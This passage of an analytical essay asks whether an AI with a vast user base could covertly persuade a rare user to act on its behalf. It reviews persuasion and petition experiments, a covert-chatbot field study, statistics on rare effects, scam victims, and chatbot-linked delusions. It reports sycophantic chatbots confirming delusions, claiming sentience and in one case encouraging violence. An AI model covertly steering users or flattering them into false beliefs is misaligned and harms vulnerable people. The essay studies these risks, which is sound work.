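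In the first experiment, people who had the persuasive conversation were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign the petition. In the second, which used instructions designed to produce action, they were 19.7 points more likely. The conversations took about seven minutes on average. They had a smaller effect on giving. In the first experiment, people gave the petition's sponsor 8 pence more out of their bonus, and in the second they were 6.1 points more likely to choose the sponsor over another charity.

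The models and methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures. It raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine every technique.

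The low correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With only 15 combinations, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the range is even wider with eight strategies. All eight strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which left little variation to predict. The fact-based strategy's poor result is more convincing because it matches the first experiment, where facts also clearly helped with opinions but not with signatures.

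These correlations also don't show whether the people whose opinions moved most were the ones who signed, because they compare models and strategies rather than individuals. The researchers suspect that changing minds and prompting action are separate processes, partly because the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. If so, experiments on opinions could be a very poor guide to which system would be best at recruiting a helper.

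AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues hired 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children, and had them compete with AI. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any amount of it. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and AI increased it by 21 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect from either.

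### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

In all these experiments the AI went straight to the subject. A public chatbot with an aim of its own would usually have to wait for the user to bring it up, or change the subject and risk looking odd. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment much closer to this situation. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

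Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, these shifts would be 0.85 and 9 points. The share of people who supported the policy changed by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The covert effect is so small that it could be partly or wholly due to chance. If the three groups were equal in size, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two of them by about 0.04 standard deviations, or less after adjusting for people's earlier opinions. An effect of 1 percentage point, if it were real and happened everywhere, could still decide a close election, but it would matter much less for an AI looking for one exceptional person.

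Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. Differences in exposure probably explain much of the gap. If only one user in ten mentioned the policy, and covert arguments moved those users as far as the overt conversation did, the average effect across the whole group would be 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly what the experiment found. But the average would be about the same if every user had mentioned the policy and covert arguments were only a tenth as effective as the overt conversation.

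Which explanation is right matters for the weakest-link argument. If covert arguments are weak, users are fairly safe whatever they talk about. If the arguments just reached few people, a user who raises the right subject could be as vulnerable as a participant in an overt experiment, and an AI with a billion users would only have to wait for someone to do so.

Other experiments suggest that openness is not what made the overt conversation so effective. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably change how much it reduced their belief in conspiracy theories. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it claimed to be a human or admitted to being an AI. The overt conversation did, however, allow sustained argument on one subject. A chatbot that must stay hidden can't argue for ten minutes or produce dozens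 of supporting claims without giving itself away, so covert arguments may be somewhat weaker as well as rarer.

How often an AI has a chance to influence a user also depends on its goal. Many people might go eight weeks without discussing a particular economic policy, but users regularly ask chatbots about their money and health. An agent that can start conversations relies less on users to raise the topic.

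### The cost of persuading a voter

A political campaign using a chatbot has to pay to get people to talk to it. Chen and colleagues included this expense and estimated that winning one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertising.

To find the cost of a chatbot conversation, they bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, which came to $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. They assumed that each conversation would have the 5 percentage point effect they had measured after five weeks, so 20 conversations would win one voter, for $74. Offering people $1 to take part reduced the cost per voter to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, reduced it to $48.

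For advertising, the researchers assumed a price of $50 per 1,000 views. People in an experiment watch a video because they have been told to, so an advertisement in ordinary life should have a smaller effect. The researchers assumed it would have 1% of the experimental effect. Each view would then win 0.05% of a voter on average, so winning one voter would take 2,000 views and cost $100.

The comparison depends almost entirely on that 1%, which was the lowest of 12 expert estimates the researchers collected. The median was 14%, which would cut the cost of winning a voter by advertising to about $7. The researchers applied no such discount to the chatbot, although people who answer an advertisement may well be less attentive than people in an experiment. Advertising would be cheaper than any of the three chatbot methods if it kept just over 2% of its experimental effect. The researchers acknowledge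 that their assumptions favour the chatbot, and the estimate is poor evidence that chatbots are cheaper.

The study is better evidence of how few people will talk politics with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the $1 offer, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would win about 5,500 votes.

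Outsiders who want to use a chatbot for persuasion face this obstacle. An AI that already talks to a billion people each week wouldn't have to get their attention, but it would still have to steer the conversation to the subject.

### Why so little AI persuasion is visible

Even if AI can out-argue world champions, *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds almost no sign of its influence in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans, who lost heavily, accounted for about 90% of this. Polls in important races underestimated the Democrats by about four points, whereas successful AI persuasion by Republicans should have led polls to overestimate the Democrats. Foreign influence campaigns have done no better. OpenAI's first report on such campaigns using its models covered five operations, none of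 which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how widely a campaign spreads.

Tadepalli argues that experiments make persuasion unusually easy. Participants sign up, read long messages and tend to trust the AI, and anyone willing to take part probably doesn't hold their views very strongly. In ordinary life, the persuader first has to get people to listen. Simon agrees that getting people's attention is harder than winning an argument.

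Much of the evidence from the midterms doesn't concern conversations, though. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that the advertisements were mostly altered or invented images and videos, many too absurd to believe. Their failure shows little about what a chatbot could do in ten minutes of argument. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. A covert campaign that worked well might also be among the last to be discovered, and CNA quotes a political scientist who warns that some attempts at interference may not have come to light.

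Canvassing by text message, for which some campaigns used AI chatbots, is the closest match to the experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one Democratic firm sent more than 3 million texts, which led to more than 35,000 conversations, a rate of just over 1%. Tadepalli cites another campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied.

If each of those 35,000 conversations had worked as well as an experimental one and gained the 5 pp that Chen and colleagues assumed, the firm would have won about 1,750 voters across all its campaigns, too few to see in the election results. Tadepalli is right that success in experiments has not turned into electoral power, but the results would look the same whether AI is unpersuasive outside experiments or hardly anyone stays to listen.

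Chatbots with large audiences mostly did not try to persuade their users. Between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for information about elections, depending on how pollsters ask, according to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). In the last days before the midterms, researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask it the same election questions from their own accounts. ChatGPT recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. When its memory of earlier conversations was on, its answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party, which would reinforce people's views more than change them. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports no detectable persuasion from conversations with models that were not instructed to argue for a side, but a clear effect from models that were.

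The weakest-link argument is about a system that has an enormous audience and is told to persuade it. Campaigns' persuasive chatbots have had small audiences, and AI companies haven't told their widely used chatbots to persuade people. The absence of visible effects in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence against the argument. Kalla's experiment bears on it more directly because it gave a chatbot a hidden aim and regular users.

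### What the experiments asked people to do

The participants in these studies were volunteers, usually paid. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* points out that people who enrol in an election experiment may differ from other voters, and that they know they are in one. Someone who has agreed to spend ten minutes discussing politics is probably easier to reach than someone interrupted at home.

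The requests were also small. People lose nothing by changing a survey answer. Signing a petition means giving a name and an email address, and perhaps getting some unwanted messages. The donations came out of bonuses of a few pounds at most, which the researchers had provided. All the requests were lawful, and participants could talk about them to anyone.

How easily people are persuaded depends on what they are asked to do, so a rise of 19.7 percentage points in petition signing doesn't show how many people would send an AI their savings or let it into their employer's computers. Presumably far fewer would. But the AI in these experiments had only a few minutes with a stranger, whereas a chatbot or agent may have months with someone who has come to rely on it. Nobody has run an experiment that combines a long relationship with a serious request. None of these studies asked anyone to keep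 a secret, risk their job, break the law or harm another person, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve a study that did.

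## What average effects reveal about the most persuadable people

The weakest-link argument depends on a few people who respond far more strongly than the average participant in these experiments. The averages don't show whether a billion users would include many such people or none.

### One average, many possible distributions

A conversation that raises the mean rating by 12 points on a 100-point scale may have moved everyone 12 points. It may instead have moved 12% of people the full 100 points, from complete disagreement to complete agreement, and left everyone else unchanged. The average effect is the same in both cases, but an AI looking for a devoted helper would be much more likely to find one in the second.

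*Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) plots several patterns of individual effects that all average 0.1. In one, the effect on each person is exactly 0.1. In another, effects vary widely and some are negative. In a third, most people don't respond at all and a few respond strongly. The weakest-link argument depends on this third pattern.

Their medical example shows that the same average can come from very different individual effects. A doctor planning a trial expected a drug to raise survival by 25 percentage points. Out of 1,000 patients, the drug might save 250 and make no difference to the other 750, of whom 300 would live and 450 would die either way. In that case, no patient would get a 25-point benefit. The average would also be 25 points if the drug saved 350 people and killed 100.

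A group of 12% is also far larger than the group of highly persuadable people who matter here. If one person in a million moved 100 points and nobody else moved at all, the average effect would be 0.0001 points. With 20,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the groups by 0.25 points, 2,500 times as much. So even a finding of no average effect would be almost no evidence about whether such people exist.

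Researchers can't settle this by measuring the effect on each person, because only one of that person's two possible outcomes happens, the one with the persuasive conversation or the one with the control conversation. As *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects* (2022) puts it, "when we see one, we cannot see the other". Giving everyone both conversations in turn doesn't solve the problem, because people who hear the arguments first can't unhear them before the control conversation.

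In most persuasion experiments, participants give a rating before and after the conversation, but the conversation may not be what changed a particular person's rating. Someone who goes from 40 to 70 may have misread the first question or be in a better mood by the second. Researchers can use the control group to estimate how much ratings generally change without the persuasive conversation, but not how much this person's rating would have changed.

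Researchers can learn more by comparing all the ratings in the two groups instead of only the means. If 12% of people had jumped to 100, the persuaded group would contain a cluster of 100s that the control group lacked. But different individual changes can produce the same set of ratings. Suppose half the control group rates a policy at 40 and half at 60, while half the persuaded group rates it at 50 and half at 70. Everyone may have moved up by 10 points, or the conversation may have moved some people from 40 to 70 and others from 60 to 50. Ratings taken beforehand would show which happened, but the same ambiguity would remain among people who started with the same rating.

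### Bounds on the share of people moved

With a yes-or-no outcome, such as signing a petition, an experiment can set limits on how many people the conversation persuaded. The signing rate is *p*₁ with the conversation and *p*₀ without it. Some people would sign in both cases, and others would sign in neither. The conversation persuades a third group to sign and may deter a fourth group who would otherwise have signed.

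The difference *p*₁ − *p*₀ is the share of people moved minus the share put off. The share moved must therefore be at least *p*₁ − *p*₀. It can't exceed *p*₁, because everyone who was moved signs after persuasion, and it can't exceed 1 − *p*₀, because none of them would have signed without it. So:

max(0, *p*₁ − *p*₀) ≤ share moved ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀)

*What's the Harm?* (2022) uses the same reasoning to set upper and lower limits on the share of people a treatment harms. A larger sample won't close the gap between these limits. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) states that even a randomized trial can't determine the probability that a treatment benefits someone without strong, untestable assumptions.

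In the second petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, persuasion raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points, so it moved at least 19.7% of people. The upper limit depends on how many people would have signed anyway. These control-group rates are illustrations:

| Signing rate without persuasion | Signing rate with persuasion | Smallest share moved | Largest share moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
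| 5% | 24.7% | 19.7% | 24.7% |
| 20% | 39.7% | 19.7% | 39.7% |
| 40% | 59.7% | 19.7% | 59.7% |
| 60% | 79.7% | 19.7% | 40% |

The conversation can't have moved more than about 60% of people, whatever the control-group rate. In the first experiment, where the effect was 12.8 percentage points, the share moved must be between 12.8% and about 56%.

The upper limits require odd behaviour. In the second row, the conversation could have moved 39.7% of people only if it also put off all of the 20% who would have signed without it. If it put nobody off, it moved 19.7%. The true figure is probably much closer to 19.7%, although the signing rates alone can't prove it.

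Dividing people into groups can narrow the range of possible values for the share moved. Suppose half the participants already support the cause, and persuasion raises their signing rate from 60% to 90%. Among the other half, it raises the rate from 0% to 9.4%. The overall effect is again 19.7 points, and the overall rates of 30% without persuasion and 49.7% with it would allow the share moved to be as high as 49.7%. But at most 40% of the supporters can have been moved, since the other 60% would have signed anyway, and exactly 9.4% of the others were moved, since none of them would have signed without persuasion. The upper limit for all participants therefore falls to 24.7%, the average of 40% and 9.4%.

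This difficulty largely disappears for the requests that matter most to the weakest-link argument. Hardly anyone would break into their employer's computers after an unrelated conversation with an AI about recycling, so *p*₀ is close to zero. If it is exactly zero, both limits equal *p*₁, and the share moved is the share who comply, which is the *p* in the at-least-one formula. But *p* may be so small that no experiment would include anyone who complied.

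### What a large sample can rule out

Suppose researchers make a serious request of *n* randomly chosen people and everyone refuses. If a share *p* of the population would comply, the chance that all *n* refuse is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls as *p* rises, and the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which it reaches 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3.

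If 50,000 people all refused, for example, the upper bound would be about 6 in 100,000.

| Number of people who all refuse | 95% upper bound on the share who would comply | The same share of a billion users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 14,779 (as many as in the petition experiments) | 2 in 10,000 | 203,000 |
| 50,000 | 6 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
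| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The 60,000 is the largest number of such users that the result leaves plausible, and the true number could be zero. But if only one person in a million would comply, a study of 50,000 people would have a 5% chance of including even one. To rule out even a single such user, a study would need more participants than there are users.

The actual experiments rule out much less than the table suggests, because nobody made a serious request in them. Even if someone had, the people in the control group wouldn't count towards *n*, since nobody would have tried to persuade them. A test that recognised only half of the people with the trait would double the upper bound. The calculation also assumes a random sample of users, but these participants had signed up to a survey website. If the most persuadable people rarely do that, a study could miss them no matter how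 many volunteers it recruited.

A positive result would be much more informative than a null one. If one of 50,000 randomly chosen people complied, the 95% confidence interval for the number of such people in a billion would run from about 500 to 110,000. Experiments of a feasible size could therefore confirm that persuadable users exist, but not that there are none.

### How much groups differ

Researchers usually look for variation by splitting participants into groups and comparing average effects. In their experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues split participants in 14 ways, by demographic, political and psychological traits, into 49 groups. AI had a statistically clear lead over the human persuaders in 45 of them, ranging from 3.3 to 9.0 percentage points.

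The result measures AI's advantage over humans, not its total effect. A group that humans moved by 2 points and AI by 8 would have the same 6-point gap as a group that humans moved by 12 and AI by 18, though the second group would be much easier to persuade. The result therefore shows that AI's lead doesn't come from one unusual kind of person, but not that all kinds of people are equally persuadable.

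Only two of the 14 traits, knowledge of the issue and starting opinion, clearly changed the size of AI's lead. The lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. It was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed to the AI's position and 3.7 among those who started out fairly favourable.

Of the people who initially opposed the position AI argued for, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different classes of human persuader. The 48% includes people who would have crossed the midpoint without being persuaded, and those who started just below it needed to move only a few points. The comparison with humans is more useful because a similar share of opponents would have crossed anyway in both groups. AI's conversion rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of humans. By the same reasoning as for the petition,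 AI would convert at least 16.5% of opponents whom a human persuader would not.

Other experiments also found larger effects on people who disagreed at the start. In the 2025 opinion experiments, the average effect was 9.4 points for everyone and 15.2 points for people who initially disagreed. Hackenburg and colleagues used machine learning to find the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training. They estimated that it would move people by 15.9 points on average and initial opponents by 26.5 points.

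Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in November 2025, when they had chatbots argue against the existing views of 6,157 people on the minimum wage and college fees for illegal immigrants. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most persuasive model, raised support by 26.2 percentage points among people who had opposed a policy, but raised opposition by only 11.8 points among people who had supported it. Both groups began by disagreeing with the chatbot, so disagreement can't explain this difference. The supporters may have been harder to persuade, or the chatbot may have had better arguments for these policies than against them. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations, because each person's existing view determined which side the chatbot took.

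The results were different for action. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that changes in opinion came mainly from people who did not already support the petition, but the extra signatures did not. They had not planned this analysis for the first experiment, and they describe it as exploratory, so it needs repeating. But it makes sense that someone who already agrees with a cause has little room to agree more and may still need a push to act. If the same is true of more serious requests, the easiest person for an AI to recruit may be someone who already supports its goal and whose opinions it would hardly change.

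These comparisons can find large differences between large groups, but even that takes a lot of data. Gelman and colleagues note that estimating how an effect differs between groups can take 16 times as many people as estimating the effect itself. The estimated difference in effect between two halves of a sample is twice as uncertain as the estimated average effect. If the difference is also half as large as the average effect, it is four times as hard to distinguish from chance, and making up for that takes 16 times as many people.

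Splitting the results by age, party or knowledge would not reveal a trait found in one person in 100,000. If one in every 100,000 people in each group had the trait and moved by 100 points, every group's average would rise by 0.001 points, and the groups would look alike.

A better way to study individuals would be to see whether the same people are easily persuaded on several issues. The experiments with expert persuaders included 16,088 opinion conversations with 4,055 people, about four each. If chance typically shifts one person's rating by 15 points in a single conversation, it shifts their average over four conversations by about 7.5 points. If people's true susceptibility also varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, these averages would have a standard deviation of about 9. A study of thousands of people could easily detect the difference between 7.5 and 9. But it would measure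 only the ordinary spread of susceptibility. To say anything about one person in a million, researchers would have to assume a normal curve or a heavy tail.

### Parallel persuasion and the case against gullibility

Two lines of research suggest that people are steadier than the weakest-link argument implies. In the first, the political scientist Alexander Coppock tested whether information pushes some people in the opposite direction from the one intended. Across 20 experiments, Coppock (2016) found no group, defined by demographics, prior opinions or both, that moved away from the information on average. Most of the changes lasted at least ten days. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) argues that supporters of opposing parties change their views by roughly similar amounts in response to the same information.

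Coppock describes people as forming a weighted average of what they believed before and what they have just learned. This could explain part of the gap between opponents and supporters in the AI experiments. Suppose a chatbot's case points to a rating of 100 and everyone gives it a weight of 15%. Someone who starts at 20 moves 12 points, while someone who starts at 80 moves 3. The opponent changes four times as much even though both people are equally open to the evidence.

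The research also makes it more plausible that the petition conversations put few people off, and so moved close to 19.7% of participants. But it deals with group averages. If Democrats and Republicans each included one person in 100,000 who would do almost anything a chatbot suggested, the two parties' averages would still move in parallel. Coppock's finding is good evidence against large blocs of unusually persuadable people, but it can't rule out a group this small.

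In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues more broadly that people are much less gullible than most of us suppose. If our ancestors had believed whatever they heard, speakers would have exploited them until it was no longer worth listening, and communication would have broken down. People therefore compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the reasons for it and consider whether the speaker is competent and honest. Mercier argues that propaganda, advertising and demagogues mostly fail to change minds, and do best with messages people are already inclined to accept. The extra petition signatures from existing supporters fit this account well.

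Mercier also points out that people often say they believe something without acting as if it were true. In 2016 a rumour spread that a child abuse ring was operating from a pizzeria in Washington. Many Americans told pollsters they believed it. Almost all of them did nothing, or at most left the restaurant a bad review, but one man drove there with a rifle and fired it inside.

This is reassuring evidence about ordinary believers. But the weakest-link argument is about people like the man with the rifle, who acted even though everyone else did not. An evolutionary argument explains why most people have a capacity, but some people can still lack it or have less of it at certain times, just as some people are blind although most see well.

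Vigilance also doesn't guarantee protection against an AI that has earned trust. Someone who judges sources by their record will tend to believe an adviser that has nearly always been right. Mercier's account is therefore compatible with the earlier example of the politician deceived about a colleague. His account counts most against the idea that a chatbot could talk a random stranger into anything.

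### People who respond to scams again and again

Fraud provides evidence about how people respond to requests that cost them money. *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites a large review, which estimated that 5.4% of older adults, about one in 18, fall for mass-marketing fraud each year. These are scams sent to many people by post, phone or the internet, such as letters promising a lottery prize in return for a fee. The researchers think the true figure is higher because most victims never report the fraud.

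The scammers' own records avoid this problem. Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2025), in *Using Scammers' Data*, studied four mail fraud operations that together covered almost 20 years. Of the victims, 62% responded more than once, and a small percentage accounted for most of the losses. Chronic victims, who responded more than 20 times, made up 8.8% of victims.

DeLiema and colleagues surveyed households whose payments US postal inspectors had intercepted on the way to scammers. The first batch contained 16,903 usable return addresses, but only 2,857 different ones, or about six payments per address. The respondents reported an average of 7.6 incidents in the past year across five kinds of fraud, with a standard deviation of 11.2. If they had all been equally likely to fall for each scam and the incidents had been independent, the standard deviation would have been about 2.8.

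So a few people account for a large share of the compliance, as the weakest-link argument would predict. About a third of respondents reported no incidents, even though inspectors had recently intercepted a payment from their address. Some may have been other members of the household, but others had probably forgotten, felt too embarrassed to say or not realised that it was a scam. An experiment that relied on people to report their own susceptibility could miss some of the most susceptible.

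It is less clear that these people were different to begin with. Criminologists distinguish lasting differences between people from state dependence, in which being defrauded once makes a person more likely to be defrauded again. Snyder and Golladay, in *It Happened Again*, compared single and repeat victims of financial fraud in a US survey and found some support for state dependence but less for lasting differences.

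Scammers' methods could easily produce this pattern. *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation* describes how they use mass mailings to find people who respond, then target them more directly. According to *Love as Bait*, a review of romance scams, scammers also share victims' details on "sucker lists", and some pose as a service that will recover the lost money for a fee. Two equally cautious people might receive the same letter on different days. One is tired and replies, and over the next year gets 50 more letters while the other gets none. The first person may then look like a chronic victim, even though the two originally differed only in how tired they were when the letter arrived.

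State dependence would mean that persuadability is partly a result of what has already happened to someone, and not only a fixed trait of a few people. There might then be few extremely persuadable users at any moment, but many who could become more persuadable after agreeing to something small.

Age is a weak predictor of who these people are. *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (2024) followed 1.33 million Americans who had paid mail scammers and found that victims in their 70s and 80s were only 9% more likely than those in their 50s to be defrauded again. In the postal survey, loneliness and having little money for emergencies were associated with more frequent victimization, but regular contact with family and friends offered no measurable protection. Loneliness and financial trouble can be temporary, so a person who would refuse a request this year might accept it next year.

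Scam victims usually expect to gain something, such as a prize or a partner, and they don't think they are doing anything wrong. Their behaviour is therefore good evidence that some people will repeatedly make costly mistakes for a stranger who deceives them, but much weaker evidence that anyone would knowingly harm others because a chatbot asked. The chatbot request most like a scam is one that hides its purpose and seems to benefit the person who carries it out.

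## Users strongly affected by chatbots outside experiments

Some people have developed delusions while using chatbots in ordinary life, and a few have acted on them. These cases are the most direct evidence about strongly affected users, but there is no control group, so it is hard to tell what would have happened without the chatbot.

### OpenAI's weekly figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious trouble in a given week. The Decoder converted these shares into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. The last column below applies the same shares to the 1.2 billion users of late 2026.

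| Sign | Share of weekly users | Out of 800 million | Out of 1.2 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the model and its users have changed since October 2025. The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once.

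OpenAI warns that it has to accept some false alarms from its detection methods to catch enough real cases. When cases are this rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose 0.02% of users are really psychotic or manic in a given week, and the system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.07% of users, matching OpenAI's figure, and almost three quarters of those flags would be false alarms.

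Many of the real cases would have happened without ChatGPT. Schizophrenia affects roughly one person in 300 worldwide, so a random 800 million people would include about 2.7 million with that condition alone, nearly five times OpenAI's 560,000. ChatGPT's users are not a random sample, and people with schizophrenia are not always acutely ill, so this comparison doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless. But OpenAI's figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has made ill, or how many would do what a chatbot asked. Someone who thinks strangers are stealing their thoughts may trust a chatbot completely, or may believe the chatbot is stealing them too.

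### Distorted beliefs and regretted actions

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what users did. It covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, Claude models rated the conversations and summarised groups of similar ones.

The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. They also looked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

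| Distortion | What counts as severe potential | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Of reality | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Of value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Of actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

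The last column includes conversations with only moderate potential, so it is not a fraction of the column before it. It represents about 720 conversations in which someone adopted a distorted belief and 270 in which someone acted against their own values. Users in the first group came to believe, for example, in conspiracies against them, and some ended relationships, moved home or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended. Users in the second group sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and then regretted it.

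These actions require far more of people than signing a petition does. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day and people used it as they use Claude, about 48,000 of them would show signs that the user had adopted a distortion.

The most common mechanism was sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. Users brought a suspicion and asked whether they were right, Claude confirmed it, and they returned with a larger one. Claude rarely invented the false belief. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, so training on user approval could encourage this behaviour.

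The rates are approximate. They are per conversation, not per person, and cover only one company's users. The researchers couldn't follow a user from one conversation to the next, so they would have missed anyone who acted on Claude's advice and never mentioned it again. They also filtered out conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, because they didn't think Claude should empower such users. This makes sense for a study of disempowerment, but it removes some of the users who were already willing to hurt someone, who matter most to the weakest-link argument.

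### Delusions in medical records

Medical records cover fewer people, but a clinician has met each of them. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients, about one in 7,700, who had a psychotic disorder and whose notes linked chatbot use to worse symptoms.

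The researchers say their figure of 0.013% converges with OpenAI's estimates. The similarity means little, because their figure is a share of mental health patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's estimates are shares of all its users and messages in a week. The records probably also miss many cases, since clinicians may never learn about a patient's chatbot use unless they ask.

The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients. In six, the AI had become the subject of the delusion, and it seemed to have brought on symptoms in only three previously healthy people. But 17 of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 psychotic patients whose chatbot use seemed neutral. Chatbots may therefore do the most harm when someone is just becoming ill and nobody has noticed yet. Or clinicians may ask more questions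 during a first episode, and so hear more about chatbots.

Psychiatrists in the Central Denmark Region ran a similar search of the records of nearly 54,000 patients. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them. Delusions were the most common problem, with 11 cases. The search also found 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently helpful ways, such as for company or to learn about their illness.

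Neither study can show that chatbots caused the harm. If 25 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year, 800 million users would include 200,000 new cases a year even if chatbots had no effect. Many of those people would leave transcripts full of delusions. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of psychiatric patients' use of language models, concludes that the evidence so far cannot establish that talking to a chatbot causes or worsens psychosis.

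Single cases are often just as hard to interpret. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. The paper attributes the episode itself to a substance. A 26-year-old American woman with no history of psychosis came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. Her chatbot had told her that she wasn't crazy, but she had also been sleeping too little. The case for a chatbot's influence is stronger for a man in his twenties who developed delusions while using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, because neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness. But people with no such history sometimes develop psychosis without a chatbot being involved.

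### The chat logs of 19 harmed users

Chat logs show how users' beliefs and chatbots' replies developed together. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbots had harmed them. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. Many of the people came from a support group, and the researchers kept only logs with signs of delusion, so the sample shows what these conversations are like but not how common they are.

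A language model labelled the messages and agreed with human reviewers about 78% of the time on a test sample. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in about a fifth, the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. In one exchange, a user wondered whether an AI's inability to feel stillness might keep it from being sentient, and the chatbot called this a huge potential angle in AI research and philosophy.

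After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in a long conversation may have been more likely to send them.

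The researchers also found 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged these thoughts, a third of cases and 17%. The 17% may be a mistake, since the paper also gives 16.7% as the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence. One man wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him. The reply is appalling, but it is hard to see what goal it could have served, since it made the violence depend on a step that nobody could carry out.

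### Lawsuits over deaths and violence

The case that most resembles the weakest-link argument is an allegation in a lawsuit. Joel Gavalas sued Google in March 2026 over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida who had turned to Gemini for comfort during a divorce. O'Brien (2026) reports the family's claims and Google's response in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*.

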